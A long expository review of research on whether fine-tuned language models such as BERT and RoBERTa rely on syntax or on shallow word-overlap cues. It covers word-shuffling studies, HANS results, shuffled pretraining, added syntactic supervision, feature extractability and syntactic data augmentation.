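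Pham and colleagues found part of the mechanism that QNLI classifiers use instead. One passage states how long Phillips managed the Apollo programme. A RoBERTa classifier was 99% confident that the passage also answers "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" In 15 of the model's 144 attention heads, the largest weights between question and passage tended to link similar words. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. Unlike the shuffling results alone, this is direct evidence that a fine-tuned classifier uses word matching.

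In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tried 100 random word orders for each MNLI pair, shuffling both the premise and the hypothesis so that no word kept its original position. For 98.7% of the pairs, a RoBERTa-large classifier gave the correct label for at least one order, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the original text.

The 98.7% figure is less striking than it sounds, because a program that guessed among three labels 100 times for each pair would almost certainly be right at least once on every pair. A better measure is the share of shuffled versions a classifier labels correctly, counting only pairs it got right in their original order. This was 70.7% for RoBERTa-large and 77.5% for DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT. Guessing would give 33%, and a classifier that ignored word order completely would score 100%. The models were therefore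 much less sensitive to word order than one might expect, but it did affect their predictions.

Two experts in inference labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues had selected only pairs that RoBERTa got right, so its score on them was necessarily 100%. The comparison therefore shows that the task is hard for people, but it doesn't measure how much better the model is.

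### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Suppose a classifier works out who did what whenever it can, and otherwise counts shared words. For the premise "The doctor thanked Maria in the lobby" and the hypothesis "The doctor thanked Maria", both methods predict entailment. If a researcher scrambles the sentences, the classifier switches to counting and gives the same answer, even though it used syntax on the original text. To detect that use of syntax, the researcher needs pairs on which the two methods disagree, such as those in HANS.

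A classifier may also infer some of a shuffled sentence's original order from its words. For example, "cat", "mouse", "hungry", "scared" and "chased" probably come from "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse". Sinha and colleagues found some evidence that Transformers do this. The models gave the correct label more often when the shuffled words were next to the parts of speech they usually occur beside.

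*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) measures how much of a sentence's word order can be recovered after shuffling. The program starts with a random order, repeatedly cuts the sentence into pieces and rearranges them, and keeps a new order if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability. The paper tests fine-tuned BERT-base on the original, shuffled and reconstructed sentences. Scores are the percentage correct, except on CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

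| Task | Original | Shuffled | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

Shuffling the words lowers BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 18 points, so BERT is quite sensitive to word order, although part of the drop may occur because scrambled text is unfamiliar. But when GPT-2 reconstructs sentences from the words alone, BERT recovers most of the lost accuracy. This suggests that BERT needs its input in a sensible order, but that the original order adds little that GPT-2 can't infer from the words.

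This supports a common defense of the models, that many benchmark tasks need little syntax. If the words nearly always determine the label, a classifier loses little by ignoring syntax, and its insensitivity to syntax reflects the dataset as much as the model. This defense doesn't apply to the failures on HANS, where the same words can go with either label.

### Larger and newer models

Another reply is that the failures are partly specific to BERT-base. The table compares Chien and Kalita's two BERT models with the 100 runs, on pairs where the heuristics are wrong.

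| Heuristic | BERT-base, range over 100 runs (%) | BERT-base, Chien and Kalita (%) | BERT-large, Chien and Kalita (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5–55 | 55 | 83 |
| Subsequence | 1–14 | 9 | 31 |
| Constituent | 3–24 | 5 | 45 |

BERT-large beat the best of the 100 BERT-base runs in all three categories, although its MNLI scores in the same study were less than 2 points higher than BERT-base's. The size of the advantage is uncertain because BERT-large can vary more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of each model on MRPC, with a standard deviation in test error of 2.24 points for BERT-large and 0.80 for BERT-base.

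The improvement was also uneven. BERT-large recognised 99% of subject–object swaps as non-entailment, but only 30% of the misleading passives. It always wrongly accepted inferences like the one from "Unless the bankers called the professor, the lawyers shouted" to "The lawyers shouted", and always failed when the premise joined two clauses with "or" and the hypothesis repeated one of them. These two errors concern the meanings of "unless" and "or" at least as much as syntax, so a low total score on HANS does not measure syntax alone.

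Scale also helps models that haven't been fine-tuned for inference. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) tested text generators on HANS with a few solved examples in the prompt. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than chance. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion, reached 70.2% with two examples, and 73% when both had the same label, because this offset a bias in its answers. More pretraining also improved its results, but by default it still relied on shared words and word sequences.

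The original weakness is still easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinarily fine-tuned BERT-base scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, with a margin of 9.8 points. Kumon and Yanaka found a near-chance HANS score for Gemma 3 1B, but that model is too small to tell us much about the strongest generators of 2026.

Shuffling tests on larger current models are available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight text generators, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without fine-tuning them. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survives a change to the text:

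R = 100 × (s_changed − c) / (s_original − c),

where s is accuracy and c is chance. With shuffled words, the four models with downloadable weights kept 32% to 52% on MNLI. The same formula gives about 64% for the fine-tuned BERT-base of Whitammer and colleagues, so the newer models seem somewhat more sensitive to order, though the two studies scored answers differently. On ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the four kept at most 27%.

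Removing all the nouns gave a similar contrast. The systems that answer directly, including a fine-tuned RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference on MNLI, where OLMo 3 kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

The models could have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new pairs based on text written after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed, all eight models still kept more of their performance on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The advantage reversed when the researchers removed function words, which carry many of these cues. They conclude that this kind of robustness reflects the benchmark more than the model.

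Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before answering, was less affected by the choice of benchmark. Without nouns, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, although it answered only 400 items per task.

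## Training on scrambled text or with added syntax

Shuffling test sentences measures how much a finished classifier depends on word order, but not whether word order helped it learn, so researchers have also changed the training. Models pretrained on shuffled sentences keep most of their accuracy on common benchmarks after normal fine-tuning, but they lose more on tasks where the answer depends on who did what. Adding syntax to the training has mostly brought small gains or none.

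### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch on several versions of the same 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. The table shows how the sentence "the old dog chased a cat" would appear in each version.

| Variant | Pretraining text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Unchanged | the old dog chased a cat |
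| Groups of four | Four-word groups stay intact, and the program shuffles them with the leftover words | cat the old dog chased a |
| Groups of three | The same with three-word groups | chased a cat the old dog |
| Groups of two | The same with two-word groups | a cat the old dog chased |
| Single words | Every word moves to a new position in its sentence | dog cat a the old chased |
| Random words | Words drawn from the whole corpus according to their frequency | is river the seven of London |
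| No positions | Unchanged, but the model has no position vectors and can't detect order | the old dog chased a cat |
| No pretraining | None, so the weights are random | – |

They then fine-tuned every model on unshuffled examples. The scores below are the percentage of correct answers, except on CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100. PAWS is a paraphrase dataset whose pairs share most of their words, such as "flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo".

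| Variant | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | MRPC | PAWS | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 86.1 | 92.5 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 94.5 | 52.5 |
| Groups of four | 83.8 | 91.7 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Groups of three | 83.8 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 94.0 | 40.8 |
| Groups of two | 83.5 | 90.5 | 70.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 50.8 |
| Single words | 82.6 | 89.1 | 68.5 | about 91 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 31.1 |
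| No positions | 63.4 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 72.8 | 57.2 | 2.4 |
| Random words | 71.9 | 66.9 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 0.9 |
| No pretraining | 65.7 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 70.3 | 56.6 | 8.1 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, the single-word model averages only 3.3 points below the natural one, while the random-word model is 18 points below. Only the single-word model can learn which words tend to appear together, because a shuffled sentence about a hospital still contains "doctor", "nurse" and "ward", while randomly drawn words lack this pattern.

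Natural pretraining raises MNLI accuracy from 65.7% to 86.1%. Pretraining on shuffled words raises it to 82.6%, or 83% of that gain. On the other accuracy tasks, excluding QQP, the share ranges from 72% on SST-2 to 89% on QNLI. These results are the basis for Sinha and colleagues' claim that co-occurrence explains most of pretraining's success. The rest of the gain still matters, since the natural model makes a fifth fewer errors than the shuffled-word model on MNLI and almost half as many on PAWS. The CoLA scores vary too much between runs to support a conclusion.

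A model pretrained on shuffled text might do well on a task because the task doesn't require word order, or because the model learns what it needs about word order during fine-tuning. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on shuffled examples and tested them on normal ones. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI, which suggests that these tasks need little word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, especially CoLA, RTE and PAWS, so the models must have learned something about word order from the normal fine-tuning examples for those tasks.

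### Shuffling harms grammar more than benchmark scores

The same models differ much more when they have to predict words. The table compares two probes with two tests of whether the model gives the grammatical word a higher probability. Guessing would score 50% in the last three rows.

| Test | Natural (%) | Groups of four (%) | Single words (%) | Random words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear probe: which word each word depends on | 87.0 | 85.6 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
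| Probe: whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 81.8 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Word prediction: verb agreement on Wikipedia, with distracting nouns | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Word prediction: hand-built grammatical contrasts | 88.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

The dependency probe finds 80% of the links in a model that has never been pretrained on a real sentence, so much of its score must come from what the probe learns from its labelled data. But on verb agreement, even the model trained on intact groups of four words is 24 points behind the model trained on natural text. Results on a third agreement test, which uses nonsensical sentences, varied too much across pretraining runs to separate the models.

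Natural word order in the pretraining text thus matters for choosing a grammatical word, but much less for predicting labels in most GLUE tasks. A model's skill at agreement is therefore weak evidence that a classifier fine-tuned from it needs that skill.

### The word order that survives shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contains clues to word order. The main clue arises because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. If "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", the pieces stay together in the right order wherever the word lands. The model can therefore learn that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences provide another clue, because shuffling so few words often leaves some pairs next to each other in their original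 order.

To remove the first clue, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled after splitting. These models' position vectors had less structure, and the team traced what remained to sentence length. Words like "thank" are more common in short sentences, so a word is evidence of how far away the end of the sentence is. The position vectors showed no pattern when the team drew words at random from the whole corpus, but a pattern reappeared when they used different word frequencies for short and long sentences.

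They also trained a linear probe to judge which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the natural model, 72% for the single-word model and 50% for the model without positions. The first two models receive every word's position as part of their input, so they can pass this test by retaining that information, without having learned anything about English word order.

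The ability to use positions is valuable in itself, though. Ravishankar and colleagues added position vectors to the model pretrained without them, just before fine-tuning. Of five GLUE tasks, its score improved only on MNLI, where adding random noise also produced a slight gain. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model some of the word order a task requires, but apparently only if pretraining has already taught it to use positions.

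Their other objection is that GLUE is too easy. They fine-tuned the same models on harder tasks:

| Task | Natural | Single words | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD: fill in a missing name using a news article (F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Winograd schemas: what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande: a larger, filtered set of such problems | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
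| Words in Context: whether a word has the same sense twice | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| COPA: choose a cause or an effect | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC: questions with several right answers (F1) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

On Winograd schemas, the single-word model does no better than the model without positions. For example, in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", "he" refers to Sid because Sid did the explaining. Both names fit the context equally well, so knowing which words occur together doesn't help. WinoGrande and ReCoRD also show large gaps, and both datasets were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve with superficial cues.

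These results limit the original claim. Co-occurrence accounts for most of pretraining's benefit on GLUE, but not on tasks designed so that it is not enough to solve them. It is less clear how much the leaked word order contributed to the GLUE scores. Ravishankar and colleagues did not measure this because they did not fine-tune their small models.

### Training BERT as a parser first

If a classifier makes poor use of syntax, extra training in syntax might help. Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, tested this by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa twice, first on dependency parsing and then on the downstream task. Their parser scores each word j as the possible governor of word i with

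score(i, j) = xᵢᵀWxⱼ + b,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the words' final vectors and training adjusts W and b. For each word, it picks the governor with the highest score, and the CLS vector stands for the root. Parsers of this kind usually have extra layers between the vectors and the scores. Glavaš and Vulić left them out so that more of the syntactic training would change the encoder itself. The BERT parser found the right governor for 91.9% of words in English web text.

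Training on parsing could also overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining, so in a second version they froze the original weights during this step and updated only adapters, small networks inserted into each layer. They then fine-tuned everything on the downstream task. The table gives accuracy in percent. The HANS scores are for the models trained on MNLI, and SocialIQA consists of questions about everyday social situations.

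| Model | Parsing practice | MNLI | PAWS | SocialIQA | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 84.1 | 92.4 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| BERT | All weights | 84.4 | 91.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 |
| BERT | Adapters | 84.1 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| RoBERTa | None | 88.4 | 94.7 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa | All weights | 87.7 | 94.9 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| RoBERTa | Adapters | 87.9 | 94.7 | 67.3 | 66.3 |

The largest gain is 3.4 points, for BERT on HANS, but RoBERTa loses 2.9 points on the same test. Chance could explain both changes. In the 100 BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on the misleading lexical overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 12 points. Those pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so this variation alone would move the total by about 2 points from run to run.

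Multilingual BERT sometimes gained more when it was trained to parse sentences in the language of the test. Its accuracy on choosing causes and effects rose from 52.0% to 57.4% in Turkish and from 61.2% to 65.4% in Chinese. But when Glavaš and Vulić replaced parsing with masked-word prediction on the same sentences, accuracy still rose to 56.4% in Turkish and 63.2% in Chinese, so most of the benefit apparently came from training on more text in those languages.

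The English results may mean that BERT already has the syntax that parsing would teach. Probes support this, as does the finding that training on parsing hardly changed the vectors in the lower layers. The upper layers changed about as much as they do during fine-tuning on MNLI, though in a different way. Another possibility is that the tasks don't need this syntax. Glavaš and Vulić lean towards a version of this view, suggesting that the structure in a dependency treebank doesn't match the kind that helps with understanding.

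Neither reading explains the result on HANS, whose labels do depend on syntax. A BERT model that had just learned to parse well still scored only 56.7%, not far above chance. McCoy and colleagues' explanation for BERT's errors fits better: MNLI doesn't make clear how syntax relates to inference. Fine-tuning on MNLI may also have erased part of what the model learned from parsing, but Glavaš and Vulić did not test its parsing again afterwards.

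A broader comparison of intermediate tasks points the same way. *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) includes BERT models that first practised either finding short phrases or solving adversarial inference problems:

| Target task | No practice | Phrases first | Inference first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling dependency relations | 76.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| Inference (RTE) | 60.9 | 64.7 | 77.4 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 63.6 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
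| Cause and effect (COPA) | 67.0 | 57.1 | 71.9 |

Training on phrases helped more than training on inference only when the target task was also syntactic. For RTE and BoolQ, training on inference helped far more.

### Supplying a semantic graph

Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, instead gave the model semantic structure as input. Their graphs link words by their roles in an event and skip words that have no meaning of their own. In a sentence about a technique that is impossible to apply to crops, "apply" links directly to both "technique" and "crops", while a syntax tree connects these words through other words.

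The researchers chose semantics because it seemed harder than syntax to extract from pretrained vectors. A linear probe on frozen RoBERTa-base scored 13.5 points below a fully fine-tuned parser on syntax, but 23.5 points below one on semantic graphs. BERT-base showed the same pattern.

An external parser produces the graph for each sentence, and RoBERTa computes the word vectors. A graph network then updates each word's vector using the vectors of the words it links to, with a separate learned function for each type of link. The classifier uses the result. The table shows scores for RoBERTa-base and includes, for comparison, a version that uses syntax trees.

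| Structure added | CoLA | RTE | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 79.0 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 87.7 | 86.4 |
| Syntax tree | 63.5 | 80.9 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| Semantic graph | 64.8 | 81.0 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 87.9 | 87.0 |

Semantic graphs give a consistent but small gain, and syntax trees give about half as much. The two-point gain on RTE amounts to about six more correct answers on its 278 test questions. On the misleading HANS pairs, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.0% for lexical overlap and from 25.8% to 29.5% for subsequences, but did not improve for constituents. The constituent pairs often depend on the meaning of a word like "if", which the graph doesn't represent.

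The graphs helped most when labelled data was scarce. With 392 MNLI training examples, they raised accuracy by 2.5 points, from 58.7% to 61.2%. With the full dataset, the gain was 0.2 points. So the classifier can probably learn most of what the graphs provide from enough labelled examples, either as real structure or as cues that work equally well.

Wu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to predict the semantic graphs alongside the downstream task. This lowered the GLUE average to 85.5, mostly because of a large drop on RTE. As in the parsing experiments, training the encoder to predict structure did not improve the classifier's performance on the downstream task. Supplying the graphs directly worked better, perhaps because the classifier's computation then has to pass through them.

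Syntactic training has clearer benefits when the task is itself a form of parsing. In *Joint Universal Syntactic and Semantic Parsing*, Stengel-Eskin, Murray and colleagues (2021) trained one model to produce both syntax trees and semantic graphs for the same sentences. Its F1 for semantic structure was 92.6, compared with 91.7 for separate Transformer models, and its share of correct syntactic links was 92.4%, compared with 92.3%. They contrast this with the negative findings of Glavaš and Vulić, but the two results are compatible. Unlike sentiment labels, these semantic graphs are derived from syntax trees by fixed rules, so syntax is bound to be relevant to predicting them.

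### Adding structure during pretraining

Structure might be more useful if the model learned it earlier. In *Improving BERT Pretraining with Syntactic Supervision* (2021), Tziafas, Kogkalidis and colleagues pretrained a Dutch BERT to predict masked words and also to predict a detailed grammatical tag for every word from its fourth layer. It roughly matched two established Dutch models trained on much more text, scoring 96.7% on one part-of-speech task against their 96.4% and 96.2%. This suggests that tags can partly replace data, but the researchers did not compare the model with a copy trained on the same text without tags. They also tested it only on tagging, parsing and finding names.

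Even artificial structure can help a model predict words. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained small text generators on made-up grammars, piano music or other symbol sequences before training them on language. The best of these models reached the same prediction loss with about 60% of the usual number of training tokens, but their scores on linguistic benchmarks did not reliably improve.

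The largest recent test also concerns text generators. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The syntactic models learned to generate brackets along with the words, as in

(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

where S marks a sentence and VP a verb phrase. A second format repeats every closing bracket. Brackets make the text longer, so the model also does more computation per word. To control for this, Wang and colleagues trained models with one or two meaningless "pause" tokens after each token of text. With two pauses the text is three times its original length, compared with about 3.2 times for the repeated brackets.

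| Training text | Average of 11 tasks | BLiMP | Other grammar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Brackets | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Brackets, closing ones repeated | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

The better bracket format raises the average by 2.68 points, but adding two pauses raises it by 2.60 without any syntax. When BoolQ is excluded, the pause model scores slightly higher. The syntactic models also had an advantage, because an external parser bracketed the questions and candidate answers. The extra computation could therefore account for nearly all of the downstream gain.

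Results with smaller models were more mixed. Wang and colleagues put the brackets in random places and fine-tuned the model on BoolQ. It scored 68.1%, the same as with correct brackets and more than the 66.7% for words only. But on summarising news articles, the model did better with correct brackets than with words only, and worse with random ones.

Correct trees have a clearer advantage on grammar. In models with 500 million parameters trained on less than a billion tokens of news text, they raised BLiMP accuracy by more than 10 points, while pauses made almost no difference. In models with a billion parameters trained on over a hundred times as much text, trees improved accuracy by at most about 2 points over training on words only. Both model size and training data differed between the two experiments, so it's unclear which one narrowed the gap. None of these models is a fine-tuned encoder,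 and the 11 tasks used prompts with solved examples, so the results apply only indirectly to BERT classifiers.

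## Why fine-tuning picks one feature over another

Training BERT as a parser before fine-tuning it on inference barely changed its results, so a lack of syntactic knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. When a linguistic feature and a shallow one both predict the labels, a fine-tuned model can rely on either. Experiments since 2020 suggest that this depends on how easily the pretrained model can learn to detect each feature and how many training examples contradict the shallow one.

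### When two rules fit the data

Suppose a classifier has to learn to tell whether the verb in a sentence agrees with its subject. In the training data, every correct sentence happens to begin with "often", and so do a tenth of the incorrect ones.

| Example | Verb agrees | Begins with "often" | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often the girls near the tree play. | Yes | Yes | Positive | 500 |
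| Often the girls near the tree plays. | No | Yes | Negative | 50 |
| The girls near the tree plays. | No | No | Negative | 450 |

A classifier that checks agreement labels all 1,000 sentences correctly. One that only checks for "often" mislabels 50, so it is right 95% of the time. It would also score 95% on a test set with the same mix of sentences, so a developer might never notice the problem. But it would mislabel every incorrect sentence that begins with "often".

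One explanation for why training might settle at 95% treats learning as compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) proposes that a learner favours the rule that takes the fewest total bits to describe and to correct its mistakes. In the example, the "often" rule leaves uncertainty only about the 550 sentences that begin with "often", of which 50 are negative. Resolving that uncertainty takes about 0.44 bits per sentence, or 242 bits in total. If the agreement rule takes 400 bits more to describe than the "often" rule, the "often" rule needs fewer bits overall.

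With 2,000 sentences in the same proportions, the corrections take twice as many bits, 483, and the agreement rule gives the shorter total description. With 1,000 sentences but 100 counterexamples instead of 50, the corrections take 390 bits, almost enough for the agreement rule to be shorter overall. Pretraining could also give the agreement rule the advantage by making agreement easier to describe in terms of features the model already has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* reports that this kind of calculation accurately predicted how trained models behaved on unfamiliar data, though its datasets were partly artificial.

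### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, turned these two influences into measurements. Evidence is the share of training examples that contain the shallow feature without the linguistic one, which is 5% in the example above. Extractability is the minimum description length (MDL) of a feature's labels, where fewer bits mean an easier feature. They compared the two features with the ratio

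MDL(shallow) / MDL(linguistic),

which is above 1 when the linguistic feature is the easier one.

They first trained small recurrent networks on sequences of ten numbers. The shallow feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target feature was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned to rely on the target once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shallow rule. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was only 0.001, and the network still made errors when a large share of the training examples contradicted the shallow rule.

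For language models, they generated sentences to test agreement, negative polarity items such as "ever", and filler–gap constructions such as "I know what you recognised". They paired the correct use of each construction with shallow features such as sentence length, tense or the presence of a particular word, which gave 20 pairs. For each pair, they fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 sentences, of which 0% to 50% were counterexamples, and recorded the lowest share at which the model's F1 exceeded 0.99. The table shows the rank correlation between the MDL ratio and this share. A correlation of −1 would mean that models always needed fewer counterexamples when the linguistic feature was relatively easier.

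| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

When the linguistic feature was easier to extract than the shallow one, the pretrained models tended to use the linguistic feature even if no training example required it. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only 20 pairs, from three constructions. For BERT, the MDL of the shallow feature alone gave a correlation of −0.71, so much of the prediction depends on how easy the shallow feature is to extract.

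These results connect probing with behaviour less directly than they first appear to. Lovering and colleagues computed MDL without freezing the model's weights, so they measured how quickly the whole model learns to detect a feature in fine-tuning, rather than how easily a small probe can read it from frozen vectors. This makes it less surprising that their measure predicts which feature the model learns in another round of fine-tuning. They also point out that they haven't shown that extractability causes the model to learn one feature over another.

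The same pattern appears when models are trained with rewards instead of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 a high reward for writing positive text when the prompt contained a target feature and negative text when it didn't. In three tasks with increasingly hard target features, the model needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples before it stopped following the shallow feature. Results were mixed on prompts with only the target feature, a combination absent from training. A model can therefore learn to ignore a shortcut on familiar counterexamples without fully learning the intended rule. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites work in which the extractability of gender in language models predicted gender bias in resolving pronouns and classifying biographies.

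A fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily rely on a feature just because the feature is easy to extract from it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied MDL probing to word overlap and negation in models trained to rely less on such cues. It reports that the training made the cues easier to extract.

### Learning to prefer linguistic features

Extractability depends on pretraining, so more pretraining might change which feature a model uses. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these models with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

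They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". A simplified version looks like this:

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | Yes | Training, positive |
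| Some cats who are eating mice purr. | No | No | Training, negative |
| Some cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | No | Testing |
| The cats who are eating mice purr. | No | Yes | Testing |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so only the test sentences show which one the model learned. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels. A model that always follows the main verb scores 1, and one that always follows "the" scores −1. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so the model could not succeed just by recognising a template.

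A model can't rely on a feature it can't detect, so Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on every feature separately, with no competing cue. Most models scored close to the maximum. Models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the linguistic features, adjectives and a construction with words such as "eager". For the other two, even the smallest amounts of pretraining were enough.

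The preference for linguistic features took far more data. On fully ambiguous tasks, all the models trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base regularly followed the linguistic feature, and it still often followed the surface one. RoBERTa-base usually ignored "the", even when that word perfectly predicted the label. The models strongly favoured capitalisation patterns over linguistic features, but they generally didn't favour sentence length.

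Adding a few unambiguous examples to the training data showed how strong these preferences were. The models trained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples contradicted the surface rule. Those trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on 1 million never switched completely. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 such examples out of 10,000.

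BERT's training text had 3.3 billion words, which is in the gap between 1 billion and 30 billion, so these experiments can't establish whether BERT falls before or after the change. The models also differed in more than the amount of data, since some of the smaller-data models had fewer parameters and RoBERTa-base came from another team's training run. A feature such as the form of the main verb is much simpler than entailment, which depends on syntax, word meaning and general knowledge. Warstadt and colleagues expect a preference for features as complex as entailment to require more pretraining.

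### Adding syntactic examples to MNLI

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypotheses. The missed connection hypothesis is that pretrained BERT has the relevant syntax, but MNLI provides little training signal for using it. If so, a few clear counterexamples should help, and examples of one construction should also improve results on others. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that pretrained BERT lacks some of the syntax and would need many examples of each construction.

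Their best method took a hypothesis from MNLI, swapped its subject and object, and paired the original with the swapped version as a new example labelled non-entailment. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some labels were doubtful, because a sentence saying that a buyer met a seller does entail that the seller met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times with each set. The baseline was 100 earlier runs by McCoy and colleagues.

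Accuracy on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads rose from 28% to 71% with 405 added training pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, and to 73% with 1,215. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table shows accuracy by type of HANS pair.

| Premise and hypothesis | Entailed? | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saw the actor. / The actor saw the lawyer. | No | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
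| The judge near the actor saw the doctor. / The doctor saw the actor. | No | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| The actor called the banker who the judge saw. / The banker called the judge. | No | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| The doctor saw the judge and the actor. / The judge saw the actor. | No | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| The actor was helped by the judge. / The actor helped the judge. | No | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| The actor was helped by the judge. / The judge helped the actor. | Yes | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |
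| The actor who the judge saw called the banker. / The judge saw the actor. | Yes | 98 | 94 | 74 | 76 |
| The judge near the actor saw the doctor. / The judge saw the doctor. | Yes | 100 | 98 | 85 | 86 |

The added pairs only swapped subject and object, but results also improved on misleading prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions. Min and colleagues take this as support for the missed connection hypothesis. Passives were the exception, and Min and colleagues suggest that pretrained BERT may not represent them well enough. Adding passive sentences to the training data helped even less, and the model got 1% of the misleading passives right.

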